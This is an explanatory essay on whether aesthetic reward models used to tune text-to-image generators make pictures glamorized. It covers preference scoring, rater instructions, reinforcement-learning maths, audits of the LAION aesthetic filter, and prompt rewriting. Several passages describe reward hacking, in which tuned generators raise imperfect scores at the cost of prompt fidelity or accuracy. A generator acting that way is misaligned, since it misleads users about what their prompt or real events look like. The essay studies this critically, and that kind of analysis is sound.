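# Do aesthetic reward signals push image generators to glamorize their subjects?

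## How image generators are trained on human taste

A text-to-image generator is a computer model that makes a picture from a written description, called the prompt. Many developers tune their generators with a reward model, a second model that takes an image, usually with its prompt, and gives it a single score representing quality or how much people would like it. Tuning raises the score, and people tend to like the results better. But people may also like golden light and handsome faces, and a generator tuned on their choices may add both even when the prompt mentions neither. Glamorization is unrequested styling that makes a subject look more beautiful, dramatic, heroic or cheerful than a plain depiction would. It matters most where a picture is supposed to show a real person or event.

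### From noise to picture

Most current generators make pictures by removing noise. During training, software blends a real picture with random noise to produce the mixture (1 − t) × picture + t × noise, where t is the blend level. The network receives the mixture, t and the picture's caption, and has to predict the direction from the picture to the noise. *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes this scheme, called flow matching, for Alibaba's generator Qwen-Image-2.0. To make a new picture, the software starts from pure noise at t = 1 and repeatedly takes a small step against the predicted direction until a clean image remains, which takes 40 steps in the report's tuning runs. Different starting noise leads to a different picture for the same prompt, and tuning makes some of the possible pictures more likely and others less.

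*Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes two other parts used with the denoising network: a language model that turns the prompt into numbers, and a compressor that lets the denoiser work on a much smaller version of the image. Qwen's developers also add a prompt expander, a language model that rewrites a short user prompt into a detailed one before the generator runs. They train the expander partly on a score for the aesthetic quality of the resulting images. Human taste can therefore affect a picture through added words about light or texture, even if the generator doesn't change.

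### The stages of training

Pretraining gives the generator its general knowledge of what things look like. Qwen-Image-2.0 trained for 700,000 steps on captioned images at low resolution, then 250,000 more at rising resolution. Developers can apply taste even at this stage by discarding images with low beauty scores. *Krea 2 Technical Report* (Lee, Millon and colleagues), which describes a generator from the company Krea, argues against doing much of this, because scoring software may mark a blurred photograph as bad when the blur was deliberate. Krea uses such scores only to drop extremely poor images.

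Fine-tuning on chosen images comes next. For Qwen-Image-2.0 it took about 10,000 steps, roughly one percent of the total, and its stated purpose was aesthetic quality. For the previous Qwen generator, *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) specifies that fine-tuning images had to be "clear, rich in detail, bright, and photorealistic", so a generator can lean toward well-lit scenes before any reward model is used. The experiments compare the generator just before reward training (the base model) with the same generator afterwards (the reward-tuned model), so they don't measure what the fine-tuning images had already contributed.

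The rest of the training relies on human comparisons. In preference optimization, the generator trains on pairs of images, one preferred and one rejected. In reinforcement learning, it makes new images, a reward model scores them, and training shifts the generator toward images that score highly. Krea 2's developers used preference optimization first, then reinforcement learning. They used machine-made preference pairs for most of the first stage and finished that stage with comparisons by in-house annotators who knew the model's quirks.

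### Turning choices into scores

A preference model is a reward model that developers train on people's choices or rankings among images. The raw material is simple: two images for the same prompt, and a record of which one somebody picked. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical tool from 1952 for rating competitors from paired contests, links those records to scores. If picture A has score a and picture B has score b, then

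P(people choose A) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. The formula gives A a 73% chance of winning. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the rater's actual choice, so it is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B. In the second case, training moves the scores closer together or swaps their order. Only the gap between the scores matters, so adding 100 to both changes nothing. *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) showed that the training objectives behind four earlier preference models (PickScore, ImageReward, HPSv2 and MPS) all reduce to this one, although the papers write them differently.

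The formula has no term for the reason behind a choice. Any feature that is more common in chosen images than in rejected ones will raise the score, whether it is a hand with five fingers or a flattering sunset. Choices are also only partly predictable. Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) reported in *Pick-a-Pic* that PickScore matched users' choices 70.5% of the time, against 68.0% for human experts judging images made from other people's prompts and 56.8% for random guessing.

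Some reward models are built without comparisons between images. The LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, a small model widely used to filter training data, rates an image's beauty without seeing the prompt. Other rewards check whether the image matches the prompt, either with an object detector or by querying a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input. The Qwen developers trained their rewards on absolute scores from 1 to 5 after testing them side by side with pairwise choices and judging by eye that the scores led to better pictures. Krea tried several designs and kept Bradley-Terry for its speed. Here, "aesthetic reward" means any score that rises with how pleasing an image looks, whether it comes from beauty ratings or from choices between images.

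### What the raters were told

Because the formula copies whatever people chose, the instructions they were given matter a good deal. Many of the scores in use still rely on three datasets from 2023. Kirstain and his co-authors built Pick-a-Pic from a web application. Wu, Hao and colleagues (*Human Preference Score v2*, 2023) paid contractors to rank images for HPD v2. Xu, Liu and colleagues (*ImageReward*, 2023) hired annotators through a professional firm for ImageRewardDB. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026) compares the wording of the three sets of instructions.

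| Dataset, and the score built on it | Who judged | What they were told |
|---|---|---|
| Pick-a-Pic (PickScore) | Web users, on prompts they wrote themselves | "Click the image you personally prefer." Ties allowed |
| HPD v2 (HPS v2) | 57 contractors with no special training in art | Rank by "universal and personal aesthetic appeal"; a better-looking, cleaner image beats one that fits the prompt better |
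| ImageRewardDB (ImageReward) | Annotators who had passed a test of agreement with the researchers | Rank by match to the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness; in most cases the last two outweigh the match |

Only the HPD v2 guidance explicitly makes beauty the main criterion. Contractors were to consider the prompt when two images looked about equally good. In one worked example, about a cat with two horns, the preferred image has elf ears where the horns should be, but the alternative is blurred and badly formed. That choice is sensible when the alternative is so flawed, but as a general rule it trains the score so that beauty can outweigh accuracy.

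Of the three sets of guidance, ImageReward's puts the least emphasis on beauty. Fidelity there mostly means correct form (for example, Spider-Man should have two legs), though the paper's summary of fidelity also includes "aesthetically pleasing". The harmlessness rule counts an image as harmful if it causes psychological discomfort. That rule appears alongside others on pornography and violence and wasn't written with news pictures in mind, but it could also cover a truthful picture of a field hospital.

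Newer instructions differ in how they treat beauty. For HPSv3, Ma and co-authors asked raters to weigh detail, artistry and aesthetics, and warned them not to consider only how well the image matched the text. In *HPSv3++* (2026), annotators pick the best and worst of six images twice, once for following the prompt and once for aesthetic quality. The paper defines aesthetic quality by realism and correct structure, and lists over-smoothed skin, a common beauty effect, as a fault. The Qwen report by Xu and colleagues, from the same month, describes a separate portrait score that rewards "facial attractiveness" as a focus of its rubric, along with realistic skin and hair.

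### Where the scores are used

*Bias at the End of the Score*, a 2026 audit of reward models by Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, describes how developers use the models' scores to filter training data, tune generators, choose among finished outputs, and rank competing models. Developers also use existing scores to filter the data for new reward models. To collect good photographs for the HPSv3 dataset, Ma's team ran an aesthetic predictor over images from the internet and kept the top 10% in each category.

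A service can use a reward score without further training the generator, by making several images and showing the one with the highest score. When Kirstain and colleagues tried this with varied starting noise and slightly varied prompts, human raters preferred the image with the highest PickScore to the generator's ordinary output 71.4% of the time.

Public leaderboards rank image generators by human votes. Visitors enter a prompt and choose between images from two anonymous models, and their votes are converted into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. Reinforcement learning raised Qwen-Image-2.0 from 1115 to 1193 on one such leaderboard. On the usual Elo scale, a 78-point lead means winning about 61% of direct contests. The gain is real evidence that people like the tuned model's pictures, but because the votes reflect much the same taste as the choices that trained the reward, it is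 poor evidence about anything voters do not notice or do not mind.

### Tuning a generator toward the score

The early method used the reward's gradient directly. Because a reward model is a neural network, software can calculate how each small change to an image would alter the score, then use that to adjust the generator's weights. The ImageReward paper by Xu and colleagues introduced this method as ReFL. They applied it at a randomly chosen step between 30 and 40 of the 40 denoising steps, because the score didn't reliably separate good images from bad ones until about step 30.

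Developers who publish their recipes in 2026 mostly use reinforcement learning in the style of group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *Flow-GRPO* (2025) adapted to flow-matching generators. The generator makes a group of images for one prompt, and the reward model scores each one. An image's advantage is its score minus the group average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes images with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. If four images score 5, 6, 6 and 7, their advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. Four images that score 6.00, 6.01, 6.01 and 6.02 get the same advantages, so training can favor a slightly prettier image as strongly as a much prettier one. The Qwen developers reduce this effect by dropping prompts whose images all score nearly alike.

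They also combine several rewards, normalizing each within the group before adding them up, and give the portrait reward more weight on portrait prompts. *JoyAI-Image* (2026) pairs an aesthetic reward with one for matching the prompt. Krea 2 uses four rewards, for general aesthetics, following the prompt, legible text and avoiding structural errors. Lee and colleagues call the aesthetic reward the main driver of the training stage.

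Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the generator on pairs of images, without a reward model. It widens the gap between the generator's likelihood of making the preferred image and its likelihood of making the rejected one, measured against a frozen reference copy. Krea's developers found that the gap can widen while both likelihoods fall, as long as the rejected image's falls faster, and that the generator then drifts away from what it learned in pretraining. They added an extra training term to limit this drift.

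Noise optimization (the ReNO method) adjusts the random noise that an image generator starts from. Software computes which change to the noise would raise the finished image's score, makes that change, and repeats. Abdel Magid and colleagues use the method on fast generators that need only one denoising step. Because the generator's weights never change, the method shows clearly how raising a score alters a given picture. It is weaker evidence about the effects of training, which has to find changes that raise scores across thousands of prompts.

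All of this pressure invites reward hacking, which means gaining reward by exploiting flaws in the score instead of making better images. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, define it as doing well on an imperfect stand-in while doing worse on the true goal. The usual brake is a KL penalty, a charge that grows as the tuned model's pictures become statistically different from the base model's. *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along* (2026) gives the ideal result in one line:

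tuned probability ∝ base probability × e^(λ × reward)

Here λ sets how much weight the reward gets relative to staying close to the base model. If the base model makes two pictures equally often and one scores 2 points higher, then with λ = 1 the tuned model will make the higher-scoring picture about seven times as often as the other. The tuned model still can't make a picture that the base model could never make.

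In the *Flow-GRPO* experiments, removing the KL penalty significantly damaged image quality and diversity. With a suitable penalty, training took longer but reached the same high reward. *Flow-DPPO* (2026) likewise reports that a moderate penalty reduced early reward hacking on PickScore and HPSv2 in a current generator, FLUX.2 klein. These results are more reassuring about collapse and broken images than about glamorization, because a KL penalty limits how far a model moves but not in which direction. If raters prefer golden light, a golden-lit picture is not reward hacking, and a model trained with the penalty can still learn to produce it.

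### What counts as glamorization

An observer can check an image for glamour, a term too loose to measure on its own, by looking at four things: light and colour, faces and bodies, mood, and pose and framing. Light and colour are the easiest to measure. For the prompt "a nurse at the end of a night shift", a glamorized image might have warm rim lighting, deep contrast, saturated colour or a softly blurred background instead of a strip-lit corridor. The nurse might have smoother skin and more regular features, or look younger or slimmer than the prompt implies. The mood might also change, with a serene smile where the prompt suggests tiredness. Heroic styling shows mostly in pose and framing, such as a low camera angle, a lifted chin, or a lone figure centred against the sky.

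Each part of glamorization counts only when the prompt did not ask for it. Rim lighting doesn't count, for example, if the prompt was "cinematic portrait of a heroic nurse". The parts can also occur separately. A picture can have drab light and a flawless face, so a study that measures colour saturation tests only one of the four parts. The published reward rubrics also cover some parts more directly than others. Qwen's aesthetic reward includes illumination and compositional balance, its portrait reward includes attractiveness, and ImageReward's rule on discomfort relates to mood. None of them mentions heroic poses, so if tuning produces those, it does so through the raters' unstated taste.

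## The view that aesthetic reward glamorizes every subject

On one view, tuning a generator on human taste changes how it draws everything, including subjects that don't need to be prettified. *Position* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, makes the ethical case for this view. Krea, the company behind Krea 2, had made a practical case a year earlier, when it released the generator FLUX.1 Krea. Neither derives the effect from the mathematics of reward training, but the derivation is short and makes the claim seem less exaggerated.

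### Average taste against the individual user

Guo and colleagues accept that any population has an average taste, but they object to treating it as a standard of quality for everybody. In their view, a generator tuned this way serves the mean preferences of the whole species, which no actual user has. They argue that reward models already work as their makers intended, by picking out pleasing pictures, so a better reward model would make the problem worse.

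Guo and colleagues' main example is HPSv3. Nearly 89% of the people who judged its images were between 18 and 40. Annotators first had to reach 80% agreement with professional artists, and the developers trained only on pairs where confidence in the raters' shared verdict exceeded 95%. Both steps are reasonable ways to remove careless clicks, but Guo and colleagues point out that they also remove disagreement, which is where unusual tastes would appear. HPSv3 gives Munch's *The Scream* a score of 5.23, while typical polished AI images can reach 10 to 15. One painting proves little about generators, but it suggests that the score has little to do with artistic standing.

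On this view, developers may also have their own reasons to avoid gloomy or strange pictures, such as reputation and legal risk. If training removes those pictures, users can't refuse the norm, because the alternative is gone before they type anything. Guo and colleagues call this pre-emptive governance. The rest of the argument doesn't depend on the claim about motives, which is hard to test. A company could get the same result just by giving customers what they click on.

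Guo and colleagues' more original claim is that users who ask for harsh pictures and get pretty ones gradually adapt to what the generator makes easily. They call this "reversed alignment", because developers meant the model to adapt to people. They connect it with value capture, the philosopher Nguyen's term for a simple number replacing a rich value in people's reasoning, as a step count can replace health. A single beauty score could do this to taste. The worry is plausible, but the paper's experiments test generators and reward models, and testing this prediction would require following users over time.

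Guo and colleagues' arguments closest to glamorization concern reality and mood. They ask whether a generator still reflects the world if every picture is polished and flawless, or whether it produces an idealized Instagram feed. They call the problem with mood "toxic positivity". Reward models tend to score happy pictures higher, so a tuned generator underrepresents fear, grief and anger, which people need to recognize danger or sympathize with others. Guo and colleagues tested the claim about mood directly. They offer only the question and a comparison with *Brave New World* for sanitized reality, and did not measure pictures of real events.

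They also take a milder position than their title suggests, accepting that a system may reasonably follow general preferences by default as long as it obeys a user who explicitly asks for something else. Glamorization mostly happens when the prompt leaves a choice open, such as when it mentions a nurse but not the lighting. So a reader could agree with everything in the paper about overridden requests and still think golden light is a fine default for a nurse. Golden light is harder to defend as a default for a flood that really happened, because the user may want to know what it looked like.

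Guo and colleagues argue that even if a pleasing default serves the majority, it harms the minority, because each prettified result suggests to users that their taste was wrong. They also argue that one model can serve both groups, and report that Google's Nano Banana and OpenAI's GPT-Image can make both conventionally beautiful and deliberately ugly pictures.

### Krea's account of the AI look

Krea's complaint is more about bad pictures than about rights. The "AI look" means waxy skin, blurred backgrounds, excessive brightness and bland composition. In its 2025 post, which *the rise of opinionated models* (2025) quotes at length, Krea traced the look partly to what developers measure. Developers built benchmarks for questions with clear answers, such as whether a model can draw a wine glass filled to the brim, and models lost the messy, varied look of early generators in the process.

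Krea also blamed the small set of scorers that everyone uses. It found that the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor is strongly biased toward pictures of women, blurred backgrounds, soft textures and brightness. A developer who selects training images with it builds those biases into the generator before any reward tuning starts. *FLUX 1 Krea*, a summary of Krea's technical account, adds that many popular scorers adapt CLIP, an older image-and-text model that processes pictures at only 224 pixels square. A picture that size has about 50,000 pixels, while one 1,024 pixels square has roughly a million. Skin texture mostly disappears at the smaller size, so these scorers are unlikely to penalize waxy skin.

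Krea's best-known argument is about averaging different users' tastes. If one user loves high-fashion photography and another loves minimalist drawings, a developer could satisfy either by training on that person's choices, but merging both sets of choices gives a preference "not biased enough to make either party happy". *Pre-training and Post-training of image generation model* (2025), a set of notes on Krea's post, lists the resulting compromises as simple symmetric compositions, softened textures and a collapse in colour grading.

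The Bradley-Terry formula helps explain why averaging would produce gloss in particular. Suppose half the raters choose the fashion style 80% of the time and the other half choose it 20% of the time. Together they choose it 50% of the time, so its reward is zero. Now suppose both halves choose soft, flattering light 65% of the time. Pooling doesn't change that preference. The tuned model therefore learns the flattering light, which nearly everyone mildly prefers, but neither of the styles people cared about, because their strong preferences conflict and cancel out. This is the strongest version of Krea's case, though Krea didn't put it this way.

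Krea based its recipe for FLUX.1 Krea on this diagnosis. It started with flux-dev-raw, a 12-billion-parameter model from the German laboratory Black Forest Labs that had not yet gone through the usual aesthetic tuning. Krea considered most other open models too "baked" to reshape. Its staff fine-tuned the raw model on images they had picked by hand to match their own taste, plus synthetic samples from an earlier Krea model. They then applied preference optimization, often in several rounds, using labels from annotators who knew the model's weaknesses. Fewer than a million samples were enough. Krea still wanted large and varied data for anatomy, legible text and prompt following, which have right answers, but it wanted one clear artistic direction for beauty, so Black Forest Labs advertised the result as an "opinionated" model.

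Krea does not object to a house style. It describes pretraining as the stage for covering everything and later training as deliberate mode collapse, which narrows the output toward a chosen part of the range. Guo and colleagues would presumably ask what happens to a user who dislikes Krea's direction. Krea argues that an opinionated model should at least please some users.

The recipe supports the diagnosis only loosely, because Krea changed the starting model, the fine-tuning images and the annotators together, so the improvement can't be credited to any one of them. The informal comparison in *the rise of opinionated models* is weaker evidence still. Claude described three photographs, and FLUX.1 Krea and an OpenAI generator made images from the descriptions. OpenAI's portrait had shiny skin and heavy background blur, and Krea's didn't. But the prompt included "a soft bokeh effect", which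 means background blur, and a "warm and inviting atmosphere", so the shiny skin was the only obvious difference that hadn't been requested.

Krea's later statements broaden the complaint. Krea describes the style of most image models as "polished, safe, and nice". In the Krea 2 report, Lee and colleagues write that many systems converged on a narrow set of default aesthetics as developers optimized for reliability, and that a prompt expander can also settle into a single high-reward house style. Sangwu Lee gave a slightly different account in a talk published as AI Engineer's *Training Krea 2* (2026), saying that the most dependable way to draw a person is to draw a boring, average one in the middle of the frame. Lee's complaint there is about sameness, and such an image isn't glamorous.

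Researchers without Krea's commercial interest report the same narrowing. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) show in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* that reward-tuned generators produce similar faces, styles, layouts and tones for varied prompts. They call this preference mode collapse. It fits the view that one look spreads across subjects, though that look need not be flattering.

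### How a small taste becomes a near-universal style

For a prompt c, let p0(x|c) be the base model's probability of making picture x, q(x|c) the tuned model's probability, and r(x,c) the reward. Reward training with a KL penalty tries to maximize

average of r(x,c) − β × average of ln[q(x|c) / p0(x|c)]

with both averages taken over the tuned model's own pictures. The second average is the KL divergence, which measures drift from the base model, and β is the price of each unit of drift. To find the maximum, differentiate with respect to the probability of each picture, while requiring all the probabilities to sum to 1. This gives

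r(x,c) − β × (ln[q(x|c) / p0(x|c)] + 1) + constant = 0

and, after rearranging,

q(x|c) ∝ p0(x|c) × exp(r(x,c)/β)

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the full proof of the formula from the section on training, with λ written as 1/β. The result is much older than image generators. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it to the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics and to control theory, and says that language-model researchers largely rediscovered it.

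Now split the reward in two. Let u(x,c) cover everything except styling, such as whether the hands look right and whether the picture matches the prompt. Add a bonus b if the picture has the styling raters like, and nothing if it is plain. Take a styled picture and a plain one with the same u. Tuning multiplies the first one's probability by exp(b/β) relative to the second's. If the styled and plain pictures as groups are also alike in u, the same holds for all of them together:

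odds of a styled picture after tuning = odds before × exp(b/β)

The prompt has dropped out of the multiplier. Nothing in it distinguishes a flood from a wedding.

This example uses illustrative figures, not measurements from any system, to show how large the multiplier gets. Suppose raters choose the picture styled with golden light 65% of the time. By the Bradley-Terry formula, b = ln(0.65/0.35) = 0.62. Suppose also that 5% of the base model's pictures have this styling, which is odds of 1 to 19. The table gives the result for that case and for subjects that have this styling more or less often in the base model's pictures.

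| β | Odds multiplied by | Styled share after tuning, from 1% | From 5% | From 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 | 2% | 9% | 32% |
| 0.5 | 3.4 | 3% | 15% | 46% |
| 0.2 | 22 | 18% | 54% | 85% |
| 0.1 | 488 | 83% | 96% | 99% |

At β = 0.2 a mild preference makes the styling ten times as common, and at β = 0.1 most pictures have it. The outer columns could represent a flood, which a base model might rarely show in golden light, and a wedding, which it might often show that way. Tuning multiplies the odds of golden light by the same factor for both, but the resulting shares differ widely at β = 0.2. At β = 0.1 the gap narrows, and most of the flood pictures show golden light too.

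The penalty fails to stop this because adding a style causes little drift. Raising the share of styled pictures from 5% to 54% increases the average reward by 0.30 and causes 0.94 units of drift, for a penalty of 0.19 at β = 0.2. Raising the share to 96% would increase the reward by 0.56 but incur a penalty of 0.55, leaving a smaller net gain than stopping at 54%. Halving β would reduce that penalty to 0.27 and make 96% the better choice. Even styling every picture could cause no more than 3.0 units of drift, because the base model already styled one picture in 20.

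Glamorization also has several parts, and each could earn its own bonus. Suppose golden light, a flawless face, a cheerful mood and a heroic pose each occur independently in 5% of base pictures, and raters favor each one 65% of the time. About 19% of base pictures would have at least one of the four, compared with about 95% of pictures after tuning at β = 0.2. Nobody has published a measured bonus for heroic poses, so that part of the example is the most speculative.

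Developers sometimes repeat the whole procedure with the tuned model as the new starting point, which compounds the effect. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that, in the ideal case, k rounds at strength β have the same result as one round at β/k. Two rounds at β = 0.2 therefore take the 5% style to 54% and then to 96%. In the paper's experiments on language models, the reward model's score followed this pattern, but the true reward was higher with repeated rounds than with one round at a lower β. Repeated training can strengthen a stylistic preference without making the images worse in other respects, which may make the change harder to notice.

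*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that as β, the weight on the KL penalty, approaches zero, the tuned model concentrates on the highest-scoring outputs that the base model can produce. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) goes further, arguing that the pressure toward collapse comes from the goal of maximizing average reward and that the KL penalty only opposes it. On that analysis, even a slight shared taste should eventually dominate the outputs of a model trained without the penalty, unless training stops first.

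### What would break the calculation

The calculation treats the bonus as a fixed amount added to the rest of the score, but real rewards may not work that way. Golden light might impress raters in a sharp portrait but not in one where a hand has six fingers. Developers also combine aesthetic scores with other rewards. If the aesthetic score makes up half the total, the effective bonus halves, and at β = 0.2 the styled share reaches 20% instead of 54%.

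GRPO has the opposite effect, because it rescales the scores within each group. If the images in a group differ only in styling, a 51% preference for the styled ones has the same effect on training as a 65% preference. The way raters' choices are turned into training data for the reward model can also exaggerate a preference. Suppose nine people judge each pair, each has a 65% chance of choosing the styled image, and the developer records only the majority's choice. The styled image would then win 83% of the recorded comparisons. A reward model trained on them would learn a bonus of 1.57 for styling, enough to raise the share of styled images from 5% to 99% at β = 0.2.

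In practice, training may also not reach the optimum. Developers stop early, often because they can see the pictures getting worse, and this normally leaves less styling than the formula predicts. A network may also be unable to represent the ideal mixture of pictures. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses this case for pass-or-fail rewards and predicts that a small β then drives the model toward a handful of acceptable outputs, well beyond what the formula predicts. The error can therefore go in either direction, so the percentages in the table are best read as a guide to how sensitive the outcome is to β.

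Another assumption is that styled and plain pictures are otherwise equally good. Golden-lit pictures might also tend to have better hands or sharper focus. Raters would then be choosing partly for those qualities, and 65% would overstate their taste for the light, although golden light would still become more common. If styled pictures match their prompts less well, a reward for prompt matching would limit their spread. Even if the two groups are equally good on average, styled pictures gain an advantage if their quality varies more, because the exponential gives most of the weight to the best few pictures.

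The claim about "every subject" depends most on the assumption that the bonus is the same for all prompts. The LAION-Aesthetics Predictor scores only the image, so a request for a plain news photograph can't lower the score of a styled one, though the bonus could still vary with what the picture shows. Preference models also take the prompt as input, so they could learn that styling suits a wedding and spoils a flood, provided that the raters chose that way. Instructions like those for HPD v2, which rank beauty above fit to the prompt, make that less likely, and Guo and colleagues found that several preference models scored the prettier picture higher even when the prompt asked for the opposite. If raters do dislike glamour in disaster scenes and choose the styled flood only 45% of the time, a reward model that learns this gives styled floods a negative bonus, and tuning at β = 0.2 cuts them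 from 5% to 2%. If the reward model instead learns one pooled preference of 55% for floods and weddings together, styled floods rise to 13%, even though the raters preferred unstyled ones.

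## The opposing views: the glamour comes from elsewhere, or is what users want

The golden-light calculation began with a base model that already lit one picture in 20 that way. If most of the glamour is present before reward tuning begins, the reward is not the main cause. Guo and colleagues think it isn't present that early. They trace demographic bias mainly to pretraining data, and aesthetic bias to the later stage where developers deliberately train in human preferences. Evidence about training images and prompts suggests that this is at best half right. A blunter objection is that rewards do make pictures glossier, but this is not a problem because people keep choosing the glossy ones.

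### The hobbyists behind the beauty filter

Developers who scrape billions of images from the web have to throw many away, and a beauty score is an easy way to decide which. Much of this filtering has used the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor. In *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) audited the predictor's scores and pieced together its history from code, a blog post and an unlisted YouTube video found through an old chat message.

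Christoph Schuhmann, a German high-school teacher who founded the non-profit LAION, built the predictor alone. It takes CLIP's numerical summary of an image and predicts how much people would say they like it, from 1 to 10. Schuhmann chose the design by looking at the results, and gave three sets of ratings equal weight because that suited his taste.

| Set of ratings | Images | Who rated them | Median ratings per image |
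|---|---|---|---|
| AVA | 255,530 photographs (60%) | Members of dpchallenge.com, an English-language photo contest site, 2002–2012 | 201 |
| SAC | 146,372 AI-made images (34%) | 294 AI enthusiasts | 1 |
| LAION-Logos | 26,730 images from the web (6%) | 18 AI enthusiasts | 1 |

Even these figures overstate how many people's tastes the data reflects, because 50 volunteers supplied 87% of the SAC ratings. The SAC documentation warns that their taste will lean "STEM, fantasy, nerdy, esoteric".

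Voters on the photo contest site compared photos on a set theme, such as skyscapes, so a 6 in one contest doesn't mean the same as a 6 in another. The researchers who collected AVA found that photos in contests on themes like fear got lower scores. A predictor trained on the raw averages could therefore learn that frightening pictures are ugly. Taylor and colleagues raise this risk but didn't measure it. Such a bias would tilt the training images toward cheerful scenes before any reward tuning of the generator began.

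### What survives the cut

LAION published lists of images at several score thresholds. About 1.2 billion images with English captions score at least 4.5, and about 625,000 of them, roughly one in 1,900, score at least 6.5. Stability AI pretrained the first versions of its generator Stable Diffusion on images from this collection, and researchers often use the 6.5 set for fine-tuning.

Taylor and colleagues found that captions mentioning women are more common in the 6.5 set than chance would predict, while those mentioning men or LGBTQ+ people are more likely to be filtered out. Captions mentioning Hindus, Buddhists or Christians are more likely to be kept than those mentioning Jews or Muslims. The audit counted 15,706 captions with "woman" or "women", more than for any other identity term it searched, though only 2.5% of the set. Just over half the images came from 25 websites, many of which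 photographers and independent artists use to show or sell their work, so the filter picks many pictures that somebody had already made to look good.

The audit also ran the predictor on art. Of 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York, 177 scored 6.5 or more, including 72 oil paintings, 60 Japanese woodblock prints, 26 watercolours and 15 photographs. Nothing from the museum's African, Oceanian, Islamic, Egyptian, or Greek and Roman collections scored that high. This may be partly because those collections hold mostly objects, and the predictor gives pots and statues lower scores than flat pictures of people and places.

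On WikiArt, an online encyclopedia of mostly modern Western art, cityscapes, portraits and landscapes make up 39% of the images but 73% of those the predictor scores at 6.5 or more. It scored 208 of 214 paintings by Édouard Cortès that high. Cortès painted Paris streets, often at dusk with the lamps lit. One of 762 Picassos scored 6.5 or more, and no Dalí or Warhol did.

Taylor and colleagues conclude that the predictor measures photorealism more than aesthetics, because most of its training images were photographs and it scores realistic art above abstract art. They accept measuring photorealism but object to treating it as the way images ought to look. But their own results fit this conclusion only loosely. The high-scoring woodblock prints aren't photorealistic, and Impressionist paintings have a slightly higher median score than Realist ones (5.89 against 5.87). Only 15 of the Met's 6,685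 photographs reached 6.5, a much lower rate than for its European paintings (35 of 2,289), although some of the photographs may score lower because of their age. Attractive views and recognizable people would be a better description of what scores highest, and that is closer to glamour than photorealism is.

The audit covers only the filter. Measuring the filter's effect on generated pictures would require training one generator on filtered images and another on unfiltered images, and Taylor and colleagues trained neither. They also point out that developers have become secretive about training data, so the predictor's role in today's generators is uncertain.

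### A filter works like an early reward

Reward tuning multiplies a picture's probability by exp(r/β). A filter multiplies it by one if the score clears the cut-off and by zero if it doesn't. The effect on styling has the same form as before:

odds of a styled picture after filtering = odds before × (share of styled pictures that pass ÷ share of plain pictures that pass)

The multiplier grows as the cut-off gets stricter. Suppose beauty scores follow a bell curve, 5% of the pool has golden light, and those pictures score half a standard deviation higher on average. Keeping the better half of the pool raises the golden-lit share to only 7%, while keeping one image in 1,900 raises it to about 22%. By this arithmetic, loose filtering of pretraining data probably does little harm, but a strict cut for the fine-tuning set can do a lot.

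The filter is a rival explanation if the claim is only that training a generator against a reward adds glamour, because a developer could drop that stage and keep the look. If the claim is that scoring pictures for beauty glamorizes them, the filter is another case of it. The distinction also matters in practice, because if a filter has already put golden light into the base model, the KL penalty helps to preserve it.

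Krea 2 offers evidence that the look can arise with very little aesthetic scoring. Its developers kept AI-made images out of pretraining and used quality scores only to remove the worst pictures. Lee and colleagues still found high saturation and texture problems in the model's early checkpoints, before any preference training. Fine-tuning on a small set of highly aesthetic images, chosen by hand, helped correct these problems. This is one developer's observation, without published measurements, but it fits poorly with the view that every round of aesthetic training adds gloss, because here choosing for beauty seems to have removed some.

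### The words people type

Many AI images look glamorous because users asked for that look. *A Prompt Log Analysis of Text-to-Image Generation Systems* (Xie, Pan and colleagues, 2023) counted words in 2.2 million Stable Diffusion prompts. "Detailed" appeared in 30% of them, "artstation" (a website where professional artists post their work) in 22%, and "lighting" in 14%. In a smaller log of Midjourney prompts, about 14% contained "cinematic". *A Taxonomy of Prompt Modifiers for Text-To-Image Generation* (2022) calls such additions "quality boosters" and lists "award-winning", "masterpiece" and "epic" among them. "Epic", which users add themselves, is nearly the only sign of heroic styling in any of this evidence.

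A picture made from such a prompt isn't glamorized in the sense used here, because the user requested the styling. But these requests can still affect the scores. Xie and colleagues' logs include the prompts behind SAC, a set of AI-made images that helped train the LAION predictor. About one in six of those prompts contained "artstation". Images from longer prompts also tended to get higher ratings, though the correlation was weak (0.20). The predictor may have learned in part to recognize polish that users had requested, and would then reward it even when nobody had asked for it.

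Researchers at Microsoft soon automated the habit. Hao, Chi and colleagues (2022), in *Optimizing Prompts for Text-to-Image Generation*, built Promptist, a small language model that rewrites a user's prompt. They first collected 90,000 prompts from the website Lexica, made plainer versions by stripping out style words or rephrasing, and trained the model to turn the plain versions back into the originals. Then they used reinforcement learning with this reward:

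(beauty of new image − beauty of original image) + min(20 × match − 5.6, 0)

Here beauty is the LAION predictor's score, and match is CLIP's estimate of how well the new image fits the user's original words. The match term can only lower the reward, and it is zero once the match reaches 0.28. Above that, only a higher beauty score increases the reward. Training also included a KL penalty.

On prompts from real users, Promptist raised the average beauty score from 5.47 to 6.26, while the score for how well the pictures matched the original prompts fell from 0.28 to 0.26. Under the reward formula, the worse match lowers the total by about 0.4 and the added beauty raises it by 0.79, so the total reward rises. For example, given "The roof is wet from the rain", Promptist added "intricate, elegant, highly detailed, digital painting, artstation" and several more terms. Three annotators generally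 preferred the pictures from rewritten prompts.

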